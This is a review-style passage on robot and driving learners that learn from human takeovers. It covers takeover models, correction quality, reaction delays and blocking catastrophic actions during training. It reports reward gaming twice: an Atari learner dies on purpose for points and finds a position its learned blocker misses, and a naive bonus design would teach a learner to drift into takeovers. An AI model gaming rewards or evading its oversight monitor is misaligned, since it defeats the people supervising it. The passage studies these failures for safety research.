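*MILE* (model-based intervention learning; Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) starts from the fact that people can't see a robot's next action before it happens, so they decide whether to take over based on what they expect the robot to do. Their decision also depends on what is at stake. They are more likely to step in when an arm swings towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one.

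Let π_h be the operator's own policy, and let π̂ be the operator's mental model, which gives the probability of each action that he or she expects from the learner. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator chooses better actions exponentially more often, so that π_h(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities:

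Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = ln π_h(a|s) − ln π_h(a′|s).

This removes the action values from the model, so the method needs no reward. The probability of a takeover in state s is

p(s) = the sum over a of π_h(a|s) · Φ(ln π_h(a|s) − m(s) − c),

where m(s) is the average of ln π_h(a′|s) over the actions a′ that the operator expects, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call a model of this form a probit model.

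For example, suppose a car can go left or straight.

| Operator would go left / straight | Operator expects the learner to go | Effort c | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | straight | 1 | 81% |
| 90% / 10% | left | 1 | 14% |
| 50% / 50% | either way | 1 | 16% |
| 90% / 10% | straight | 3 | 19% |

The operator usually takes over when they expect the robot's action to be clearly worse than their own. If both actions are equally good, it makes no difference which one the operator expects. Operators take over less often when doing so requires more effort.

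### How steps without a takeover train the learner

π_h and π̂ are unknown, so the system trains two networks: the learner's policy π_θ, which replaces π_h in the formula, and a second network that represents the mental model π̂. Training gives equal weight to two losses. One measures the formula's error in predicting whether the operator was in control at each step. The other is the ordinary cloning loss on the operator's actions during interventions.

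At a step without a takeover, the prediction loss is −ln(1 − p). In the first row of the table, p is 0.81 and the loss is 1.67. Training can reduce the loss by making the learner more likely to go straight. If the learner's probability of going straight rises from 10% to 50%, p falls to 0.16 and the loss to 0.17. Training on the operator's inaction thus moves the learner towards the action the operator probably expected. Intervention-weighted regression would instead train the learner to repeat whatever it did at that step.

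The loss also falls if the second network instead predicts that the car will go left. Training can therefore fit the lack of a takeover without changing the learner's preference for going left. In the robot experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık limited this problem by first training the mental model on three of the robot's own attempts, which they had also shown to the operator.

### Tests of MILE

In the 15-episode simulations, the method did best or tied for best on all four tasks. RLIF matched it only on peg insertion. In a second test, on opening a drawer and inserting a peg, the learner retrained after every episode. It reached the simulated operator's success rate within 10 episodes and then exceeded it, while most other methods fell short.

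The simulated operators took over according to MILE's own formula, so the simulations show how well the method works if the formula is right but can't show whether people follow it. The formula also needed tuning. Korkmaz and Bıyık set its parameter c to 3 for the spacecraft-landing game and to between 60 and 150 for the simulated arm tasks, because the scale of the log probabilities differs so much between them.

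On a real robot arm, the task was to put an octagonal block through a matching hole in a box. The initial policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, could not do it. With a human operator and three new attempts per round, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested how well the formula predicted when ten people supervising the same task would intervene. It was more accurate than a neural network trained on earlier rounds and more accurate than always predicting no intervention. The second comparison is not very demanding, since always predicting no intervention is right for the 60 to 70% of steps in which participants didn't intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık also point out that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers, which a formula based only on the current state can't represent.

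### Takeovers follow a lack of progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied this waiting directly. Eight people experienced with remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned. The resulting 24 training runs contain about 200,000 steps.

To judge the robot's behaviour, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with its action values Q* and state values V*. The only reward was for reaching the goal, so V*(s) is roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps the best policy would still need. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from the goal has a value of 0.61.

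For all eight participants, the robot's recent progress was lower before takeovers than at other times. Progress was measured as V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), the change in state value over the last k steps. The value of the learner's actions relative to the best action was nearly the same whether or not the operator stepped in, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

This result may partly reflect the study's protocol. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If those were the instructions, participants were just following them. The arm was also simulated, so they could safely wait to see whether progress resumed, which a driver heading for a wall can't do.

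From these data, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a progress-based takeover model. The probability of a takeover is

- α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ
- β otherwise.

They chose the k and δ that best predicted the recorded interventions, and used the same values for every person and task. The fitted window k is nine steps and the threshold δ is −0.158. A robot that hovers for nine steps has a progress of 0, which is above the threshold. A robot 50 steps away would have to end up about 80 steps away to fall below it. The fitted rule therefore responds more to clear setbacks, such as a dropped object, than to the stalls that motivated it. Errors in the learned values may explain some of this.

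The model's predictions for individual steps are weak. The table shows its performance on held-out data, scaled to 1,000 steps, 84 of them interventions.

| Takeover model | Interventions it predicts correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 51 | 240 |
| Value of the single action | 38 | 294 |
| Random guessing at the true rate | 7 | 77 |

Only 17.5% of the progress model's alarms are correct, though that is about twice the rate of random guessing. The single-action rule is right 11.4% of the time, so single bad actions help predict takeovers, but less than recent progress does.

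### Six algorithms in the right order

A simulated operator can be useful without predicting every takeover if it shows which learning method works best with people. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train six algorithms on two simulated tasks (48 runs in total) and ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the training with simulated operators. Training with the progress-based operator produced the same ranking as training with people, a rank correlation of 1.0.

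A random ordering of six algorithms has only a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. But three of the six are variants of the same algorithm, and two others failed to learn in the time available, so several places in the ranking may have depended on small differences. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking would still give a correlation of 0.94. Teegavarapu and colleagues had also fitted the model's parameters to human data from the same family of tasks. The match isn't circular, because they fitted the parameters to predict interventions, not rankings, but it doesn't show that the model would rank algorithms correctly for a car or a different group of people.

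The comparison shows that the choice of simulated operator affects which method looks best. HG-DAgger did comparatively well when the simulated operator reacted to single bad actions. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that adds corrections to its training data, did worse with that operator and better with one that took over at random. Results from published comparisons that use only one takeover rule, including many in earlier sections, may also depend on that rule.

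### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used the reference values to judge the corrections. The operator's action was better than the learner's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal after a correction step as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal.

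These figures probably make the operators look somewhat worse than they were. The reference values come from a policy that learned its own way of doing the task, so they may underrate good actions from a different strategy. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences. In the states where people had intervened, the final learner preferred other actions with higher values, although both it and the operators succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. But slow or hesitant actions also have lower values, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the strategies differed.

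The quality of corrections also varies within a task. In one task from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, a robot picks up a decorative knot and hangs it on a small hook. In 20 demonstrations, operators picked up the knot in much the same way, but their movements varied widely in states that required precision. The paper's method therefore lets the learner depart further from the operator's average action where the operator's actions vary more. The method reached 100% success on this task after an hour. HG-DAgger, which copies all corrections equally, fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated.

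The same paper compares two operators pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per attempt and the unskilled one 125. After an hour, HG-DAgger averaged 63% success across the two, but the lower end of its confidence range was 40%. The paper's own method stayed around 74%. With only two operators, the comparison illustrates the effect of skill more than it measures it.

Operators are inconsistent about timing too. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators videos of 100 failed robot attempts, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is longer than Sirius's pre-intervention window of about two seconds. These operators already knew how the videos ended, so people supervising a live robot may well be less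 consistent.

### Rewarding corrections but not the mistakes before them

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for corrections that are useful on average but often poor. The learner gets a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus b for each step under the operator's control. The learner therefore explores what the operator did, but can abandon it if something else works better.

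A simple version of this would teach the learner to drift so that somebody takes over, because the bonus, like RLIF's penalty, would spread to earlier steps, including the mistakes that made the operator take over. In the 100-step example record, suppose the task succeeds at step 100 and each of the 20 intervention steps earns the paper's bonus of 0.025. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses add 0.45 to the return from step 60, the last step of the drift, while the task reward adds only 0.67.

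Q-OIL avoids this by training two action-value functions, or critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, and its target is

r + γ · Q_task(s′,a′),

where r is the task reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the learner's action there. The optimistic critic has the target

r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′,a′).

Its estimate of future return comes from the task critic, whose values include no bonuses. The bonus therefore raises the value of an operator's action but not the value of the steps that led to the takeover. In the example, step 61 gains 0.025 and step 60 gains nothing.

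The learner chooses actions that get high scores from the optimistic critic. A cloning term with a small weight of 0.1 also draws it towards the operator's actions.

In simulation, success stayed stable when the bonus varied from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, success declined as the bonus grew. In a simple grid world, the bonus spread to every visited square and the learner got stuck.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself, because interventions make up a shrinking share of the data as the learner improves. This is true on average but may not hold for each action. If the learner stops using a poor correction, its data contain few examples of that action without the bonus, so the optimistic critic can go on overrating it, though a small bonus limits the harm.

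### Results with people and robots

Q-OIL had the highest success rate on both tasks in the four-person test and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HG-DAgger learned something but did clearly worse, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. That is a short training run for reinforcement learning, so the test shows only that they learn slowly under these conditions. Sirius wasn't part of this test, but Q-OIL beat it in simulation with the progress-based operator.

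Q-OIL's advantage depends on how good the corrections are. When the simulated operator's corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was widest with the weakest operators, whose own success rates were around 50%.

One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

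Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two-armed tasks, and compared it with the same method without the bonus. The model trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, and the model trained without the bonus never did. The Q-OIL model poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 trials and the other model in 3, a difference that could be due to chance. The operator was in control for 18% of the bottle training with Q-OIL and 25% without the bonus.

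### Operators respond to the robot they see

An operator's standards depend partly on the robot, although the methods in the table treat them as fixed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the others. Participants corrected the arm by pushing it to the correct hole. They believed it was learning from them, although it followed a fixed plan.

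People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and correct it later. When the arm took an efficient path, people corrected the competent robot with 14% of its path left and the incompetent one with only 5% left.

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
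| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Effort may also matter, since people supervising the poor robot had to correct three times as many failures by hand.

These rates affect what a learner can infer when nobody intervenes. They imply that about a quarter of the incompetent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% of the competent robot's. (Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7% for these shares, in the opposite order, which doesn't fit their other figures.) A method that labels all uncorrected driving as good would therefore make most of its errors in the early rounds, when the learner is still poor.

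Some participants saw a "legible" arm, which exaggerated its path to make its target clear early on, but this had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to intervene. People who pushed harder tended to place the shape more precisely, but the link was weak.

People also adapt to what they think the robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on robot teaching. In three of them, people exaggerated their movements or changed their timing because the robot seemed to respond, although it was not learning.

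### Which assumptions survive

A fixed set of acceptable states or actions poorly describes how people supervise robot arms, partly because people are stricter with a better robot. Methods that pool labels from every round, such as Expert Intervention Learning, therefore mix lenient early judgements with strict later ones. A fixed set may work better for fast driving, where the edge of the road doesn't move and waiting is dangerous, but none of these studies tested drivers.

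The bottleneck assumption still fits takeovers that follow a lack of progress, but it is a less convincing reason to give the corrections extra weight. Operators in the knot task were least consistent when making precise movements, so the least reliable actions may get the largest weights.

MILE's idea that expectations matter fits the finding that people treat competent and incompetent robots differently. But its formula would need to include memory to explain why people wait before taking over.

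The assumption that corrections are nearly optimal failed in every study that tested it, but copying corrections can still be a good way to start. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, HG-DAgger outperformed the reinforcement learning methods for the first ten minutes. It fell behind only later, when its learner needed better examples than the operators could give.

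## Late takeovers

Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both assume that the operator takes over as soon as something goes wrong. When Zhu and colleagues collected data with human operators in a driving simulator, the operators often didn't take over right away. Sometimes they failed to react in time, and sometimes they saw the car making a slow mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

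Operators take over late for several reasons. They need time to notice a problem, decide what to do and move their hands, and they need longer if they were looking elsewhere. Small errors may also be invisible until they add up. An operator who has seen the learner recover before may expect it to recover again and choose to wait, as people did when they took over only after a robot's progress had stalled. Subtracting a typical reaction time from the takeover time doesn't correct for this deliberate delay.

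### Reaction time and distraction

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take control back from an automated car. Takeover time ran from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 mean times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, a car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres, and a learner that acts 20 times per second takes 54 steps, far more than the 15-step window of Expert Intervention Learning.

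Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Alert, compared with no alert | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

At 120 km/h, a phone in the hand adds another 44 metres.

Most of these drivers got an alert, which made their job easier than that of an operator who trains a learner and gets none. But many of them were free to do something else until the alert came, which made it harder. In the partly automated cars, where the driver had to keep watching the road, the average was 2.14 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, with an average of 1.14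 seconds. If trained test drivers made most of those takeovers, the lower average may be the better guide to how quickly a professional operator would take over.

Average takeover times also don't show the worst cases. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically right-skewed, so a minority of takeovers come much later than average. These late takeovers leave the most bad driving in the log.

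An alert helps only if the machine detects its own failure early enough. In the real-car tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles warned the driver an average of only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane.

### Errors that add up

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied drivers who got no alert. Participants supervised a simulated car in a long bend. At some point the car began to steer slightly too much or too little and drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a lever behind the steering wheel. The size of the steering error determined how soon the car would reach the edge if nobody acted.

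People took over about 0.64 seconds later for each extra second the car would have needed to reach the edge. In the fitted model, they took over after 1.6 seconds on average when the edge was 3 seconds away, and after 3.5 seconds when it was 6 seconds away. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may respond to accumulated error, so that a small error over a long time has the same effect as a large error over a short time.

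Gentle mistakes therefore leave more bad driving in the log than violent ones. At 20 steps per second, the sharper drift lasts 32 steps and the gentler one lasts 70. Tuning the window to each operator would not solve the problem either, because about 61% of the variation remaining after accounting for severity was within one person's responses and only 35% was between people. Listening for target letters while supervising had a small effect by comparison, reducing the time left before the edge by about 0.1 seconds.

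### Trust

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested how people behave once they are used to a reliable automated car. In two simulator studies, 45 participants supervised the car on five city drives of 25 minutes each. The car drove flawlessly for one group, while for the other it reached a limit five times per drive and signaled the driver to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier without warning.

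In the group that had seen only flawless driving, 86% of participants intervened only after passing the sign, the first point at which the failure was visible. Two of the 22 hit the barrier. In the group that had experienced limits, 65% intervened after the sign and one of 23 crashed. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing limits kept people's trust more realistic. However, the second group already trusted the car less before its first drive, so that experience may not explain the whole difference.

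The last rounds of training may have the latest takeovers, because when a learner almost never fails, the operator has no regular reminders to watch it. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that people corrected a competent robot arm earlier than an incompetent one. But their competent arm still failed in a quarter of its attempts, so participants had regular reminders to watch it.

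### What delay does to the data

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over just before the crash, the recording shows how to avoid a nearby tree but not how to stay on the path.

Another problem with methods that use the timing of takeovers is that they depend on how quickly the operator reacts. In the 100-step example record, the drift starts at step 46 and the operator takes over at step 61. The table shows how a 15-step window performs if the operator is quicker or slower.

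| Takeover | Actual drift | Labelled bad | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 46–50 | 36–50 | 10 steps of ordinary driving, as bad |
| Step 61 | 46–60 | 46–60 | none |
| Step 76 | 46–75 | 61–75 | 15 steps of drift, as good |

A longer window would fix the last row and make the first one worse. No single length fits an operator whose delay varies.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay on copying alone by training HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot with three datasets of equal size. The operator was a program that took over with low, average or high delay.

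| Delay | Reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 ± 194 |
| Average | 3,714 ± 310 |
| High | 3,343 ± 323 |

Attempts also failed about three times as often with high delay as with low delay. Late takeovers didn't help here, though one might have expected the learner to benefit from examples of a wider range of trouble.

Spencer and colleagues had found that a moderately patient operator taught best, but they compared learners after the same number of driving steps, while Zhu and colleagues gave every learner the same amount of operator data. Both results could hold, because letting the learner make a few different mistakes may help it learn, while correcting each mistake early may give it better examples.

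### Learning from Delayed Interventions

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the operator how late each takeover was. It assumes that the operator has an internal cost c*(s,a) for each action and takes over when the total over the last w steps exceeds the intervention threshold α:

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α.

Suppose w = 30 and the car makes an error of 0.1 at every step. An operator with α = 1 takes over after about 10 steps, and one with α = 3 after about 30. An operator with α = 4 never takes over, because the errors in a 30-step window add up to only 3. But a single error of 5 makes all three take over immediately. This rule fits the slow responses to gentle drifts that Mole and colleagues observed, while a rule based on single actions does not.

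People can't state such a threshold as an exact number, so the operator picks one of four levels after the fact:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | a critical state that only an immediate intervention can save |
| 4 | a crash that has already happened or that the operator can't prevent |

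The levels describe how bad the situation was, not how long the operator waited. If another car suddenly cuts in, an operator who reacts instantly may still have to report level 3. The threshold also doesn't distinguish a distracted operator from a tolerant one, although only the tolerant one accepts the driving that came before the takeover.

The algorithm then compares pairs of segments, each w steps long, where one ends in a takeover and the other doesn't. If the takeover segment has the same level as the other or a higher one, it must have the higher total cost. For example, a segment that led to a takeover at level 3 has a cost above 3, while a segment that an operator with threshold 2 left alone has a cost of at most 2. If the takeover segment has the lower level, either segment could have the higher cost. A takeover at level 1 shows only that the cost was above 1, and a segment that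 an operator with threshold 3 tolerated may also have a cost above 1.

A neural network c(s,a) learns the costs from these pairs. If C_i and C_j are its total costs for two segments, the model's probability that segment i is worse is

e^{C_i} / (e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}).

With totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 73%. Training raises the probability of the correct answer. The comparison applies to a whole segment, so the network has to learn which steps led to the takeover. In the example record, the steps just before the drift resemble ordinary driving in many segments without a takeover, so their cost should stay low and most of the cost should fall on the drift. Expert Intervention Learning instead uses a window chosen in advance to make this division.

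Comparisons alone leave one thing open. Adding the same constant to the cost of every step changes both totals equally, so the probabilities stay the same. A second loss fixes the scale by adding random noise ε to the operator's recorded action a* and training the network to predict the size of the noise:

(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

The operator's own action then costs about zero, and other actions cost more the further they are from it.

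The policy π learns last, by minimising

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖².

The cost term applies in every recorded state, while the copying term applies only in states where the operator was in control. Both networks also have a penalty on large weights.

### Results on roads and a humanoid

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated driving tasks with human operators. An attempt counted as terminated if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. They also tested the noise loss without the segment comparisons, and a method in which people compared pairs of segments directly.

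| Training method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Direct human comparisons | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| Noise loss only | 84% | 40% | 45% |

On the highway, LfDI also drove farther on average than HG-DAgger (928 distance units compared with 510). At the intersection, the two methods completed the left turn about equally often (51% for LfDI and 52% for HG-DAgger). Other cars there sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the road, which limited how well any learner could do.

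LfDI's advantage was largest where the operators had intervened most. The highway data contained more than 2,200 interventions, because the initial learner was poor. On the humanoid, with only 150 interventions and high delay, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,739 for direct comparisons. This difference means little because the spreads were above 300.

Zhu and colleagues also changed parts of the method on the highway task:

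| Version of LfDI | Terminations |
|---|---|
| Full method | 34% |
| Several cost networks instead of one | 28% |
| Without extra unsupervised drives | 50% |
| With noisy delay levels | 58% |
| Without the noise loss | 99% |

The noisy levels were targets that Zhu and colleagues gave the operator before each drive and raised over time to imitate growing trust. When these targets replaced the levels that the operator reported after the takeover, terminations rose from 34% to 58%. The operator's hindsight was therefore valuable, but even the noisy levels were better than none. Some of the delay was deliberate because the operator had a target, although Zhu and colleagues also saw plenty of unplanned delay.

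### How fair the comparison was

Unlike HG-DAgger, LfDI used delay levels and a set of extra drives without an operator, in which every termination automatically counted as level 4. The version without these drives is the fairer match for HG-DAgger. It reduced terminations to 50% instead of 34%, which is still a large improvement over 85%. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version with noisy levels and no extra drives, which would show how well the method works with the least additional information.

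The comparison with Expert Intervention Learning is weaker. Zhu and colleagues tried only two window lengths, 5 and 30 steps, and it's unclear which steps they counted as bad in their final version. The resulting learner drove fastest and crashed every time on the highway, which they attribute to an overly optimistic cost function. But the same method crashed less often than HG-DAgger at the roundabout, so tuning may have contributed as much as delay to its failure on the highway.

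A more informative baseline would give Expert Intervention Learning the same delay levels, for example with a short window for level 1 and a long one for level 3. This would show whether the improvement comes from pairwise comparison or simply from asking the operator. The method with direct human comparisons provides partial evidence, since it terminated in 83% of highway attempts despite using at least as many human judgements as there were interventions. Extra human input alone therefore doesn't explain LfDI's result, but judgements about delay may be more useful than judgements about arbitrary pairs.

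### Moving the correction back in time

Other methods cope with delay without asking the operator about it. RIFT, for example, tolerated long fixed delays in the lander game of Pronovost and colleagues because it stayed close to a prior policy. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the delay into its model of the operator. In this model, the operator takes over at step t because the situation k* steps earlier looked too dangerous, where k* is an unknown reaction delay. In one of the paper's simulated city drives, the car left its lane several frames before the operator reacted.

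Their simpler remedy, backtracking, rewrites the learner's last M actions before the takeover. It keeps the action from M steps earlier, on the assumption that it was still acceptable, and interpolates between that action and the operator's first one. In the example record, suppose the learner steered 0 degrees at step 45 and the operator steered 10 degrees at step 61. With linear interpolation and M = 16, step 53 gets a label of 5 degrees and step 57 gets 7.5 degrees. The learner copies these interpolated actions along with the real ones.

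Expert Intervention Learning would mark these steps as bad and Sirius would ignore them, but backtracking gives the learner actions to imitate at those steps, although the new labels are still guesses. A ten-degree turn may be an emergency manoeuvre near the edge of the road, and even half of that may be too much at step 53, when the car has barely started to drift. M is also a fixed window, so it has the same difficulty with varying delays. Schwager and colleagues apply a similar correction to their cruise control, and shorten it near sharp bends for safety.

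The second remedy splits the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a compressed description of where the car should be k steps later. The lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. In training, the correct sub-goal is the state the car actually reached k steps later. With k = 30, the sub-goal for step 53 of the example record is the state at step 83, when the car is back in the middle of its lane. A late operator and a prompt one would both have brought it there by then, so the delay has little effect on the sub-goal.

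This works only if k is large enough to cover both the delay and the recovery. But the further away the sub-goal is, the harder it is to infer which current action leads to it, so Bi and colleagues treat k as a compromise.

Training the upper level has a trivial solution, like the flat score in Expert Intervention Learning. If the network were trained only to match its predicted sub-goal to the encoded future state, it could give every state the same encoding and always match. Bi and colleagues prevent this by also pushing each prediction away from the encoding of a randomly chosen state.

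They report that their method learned faster than training on demonstrations and performed better in the end, and they also ran it on a small robotic truck. These results support the system as a whole more than its treatment of delay, since a policy that plans towards a sub-goal may drive better even when the operator is never late.

### Predicting the mistake before it happens

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to prevent late takeovers. Their system predicts the car's path over the next 10 steps, or one second, if the learner keeps repeating its current action. It draws this path on the operator's screen, and the operator takes over if the path ends in a collision or leaves the road.

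Early takeovers create a different gap in the data. The car never reaches the dangerous states, so the recording contains no corrections from them. To fill the gap, each takeover also labels the first L predicted states. In every one of them, the algorithm assumes that the operator's action a⁺ would be better than the learner's action a⁻. If the operator takes over at step 51 of the example record and L = 4, the predicted states for steps 52 to 55 get this label too, although the car never enters them. The loss for each label is

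−ln σ(β ln π(a⁺|s) − β ln π(a⁻|s)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the policy π comes to favour the operator's action over the learner's. Training adds an ordinary cloning loss on the operator's real actions.

A larger L covers more of the states that the learner might reach by itself. However, the operator chose a⁺ for step 51, and it may be wrong for a state several steps later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that contains both effects. For a small enough β, the learner's shortfall in return is of the order

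√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here δ_dist is the distance between the labelled states and those the learner visits, and it shrinks as L grows. The error in the labels, δ_pref, grows with L, and ε measures how well training has fitted the labels. The bound shows why there should be a best L but doesn't give its value. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the best value was 4 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

After 10,000 steps of training with a human operator in MetaDrive, the method reached the destination in 76% of test drives, compared with 23% for intervention-weighted regression and 1% for Expert Intervention Learning. The operator controlled 29% of the steps with the method, 52% with intervention-weighted regression and 69% with Expert Intervention Learning. Intervention-weighted regression had done much better in two earlier MetaDrive studies, so the size of the gap depends on the training conditions.

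Tests that used a program as the operator show how much the extra labels contribute. The program took over whenever the predicted path was unsafe or the car was too slow.

| Training on the same kind of takeovers | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Only cloning the operator's real actions | 42% |
| Only copying the operator's actions in the predicted states | 36% |
| Only the preference labels | 4% |

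In the predicted states, the operator's action is a poor example to copy, but it is useful as a better alternative to what the learner was about to do. These tests don't show whether the display helps people react faster, because the program never reacts late.

The method also needs a usable forecast. A simple model of the car's motion, which assumed that all other traffic stood still, did almost as well as the simulator's own predictions (78%). But one second of steady steering is easy to predict, and Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. A forecast may not show that a robot arm is about to drop an object, and the display can't help an operator who isn't looking at it.

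## Safety during training and the operator's workload

A good operator can make a poor learner look reliable. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and put it over a cylinder. With HG-DAgger, the operator watched throughout training and all 83 attempts succeeded. The trained learner succeeded in only 57 of 100 attempts by itself, but in all 20 attempts when an operator could step in.

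To show that the operator keeps training safe, researchers have to count the accidents that happen during supervised training, including those the operator fails to prevent. Whether the trained learner is safe alone is a separate question, and answering it requires testing the finished learner without an operator, in situations it hasn't trained on, with enough trials to reveal rare failures.

Li and colleagues, whose 2022 driving system is described below, prove a bound that covers only the first claim. In simplified form, let ε be the chance per step that the operator takes an unsafe action, and κ the chance per step that the learner attempts one and the operator lets it through. These are the only two ways for an unsafe action to reach the road, so the expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less, is at most

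(ε + κ)/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.0001, κ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.11. The published version has a further term for the operator's tolerance, which this simpler argument doesn't need. The bound requires κ to stay small in every state, even where the operator has no time to react, and it no longer applies once the operator leaves.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a reinforcement learner could train on Atari games without a single catastrophe. For the first 4.5 hours, a human watched a slowed-down version of the game and replaced any catastrophic action before it took effect. The learner also received a penalty for attempting it. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

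The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A last-moment correction could prevent each of these, so the human didn't need to be good at the games.

| Game | No oversight | Human, then blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | over 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
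| Space Invaders | over 10,000 catastrophes | 0 |
| Road Runner | over 10,000 catastrophes (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

Road Runner was harder because dying can raise the score. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first version of the blocker prevented the usual form of this trick. After 16 million frames, however, the learner found another way to die, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker presumably failed to recognise this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames. The retrained blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

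Even in Pong, the learner still needed the blocker after it had mastered the game. It attempted a catastrophic move about once in 100 games, and the blocker stopped it each time. In a comparison where the learner received large penalties but nobody blocked its actions, the catastrophes never stopped. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone gets no new examples of the penalty, and further training gradually erases what it learned from the old ones. When they stopped training and made the learner always take its most probable action, the attempts stopped.

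### The cost in human hours

The human has to watch long enough to see a sufficient number of attempted catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

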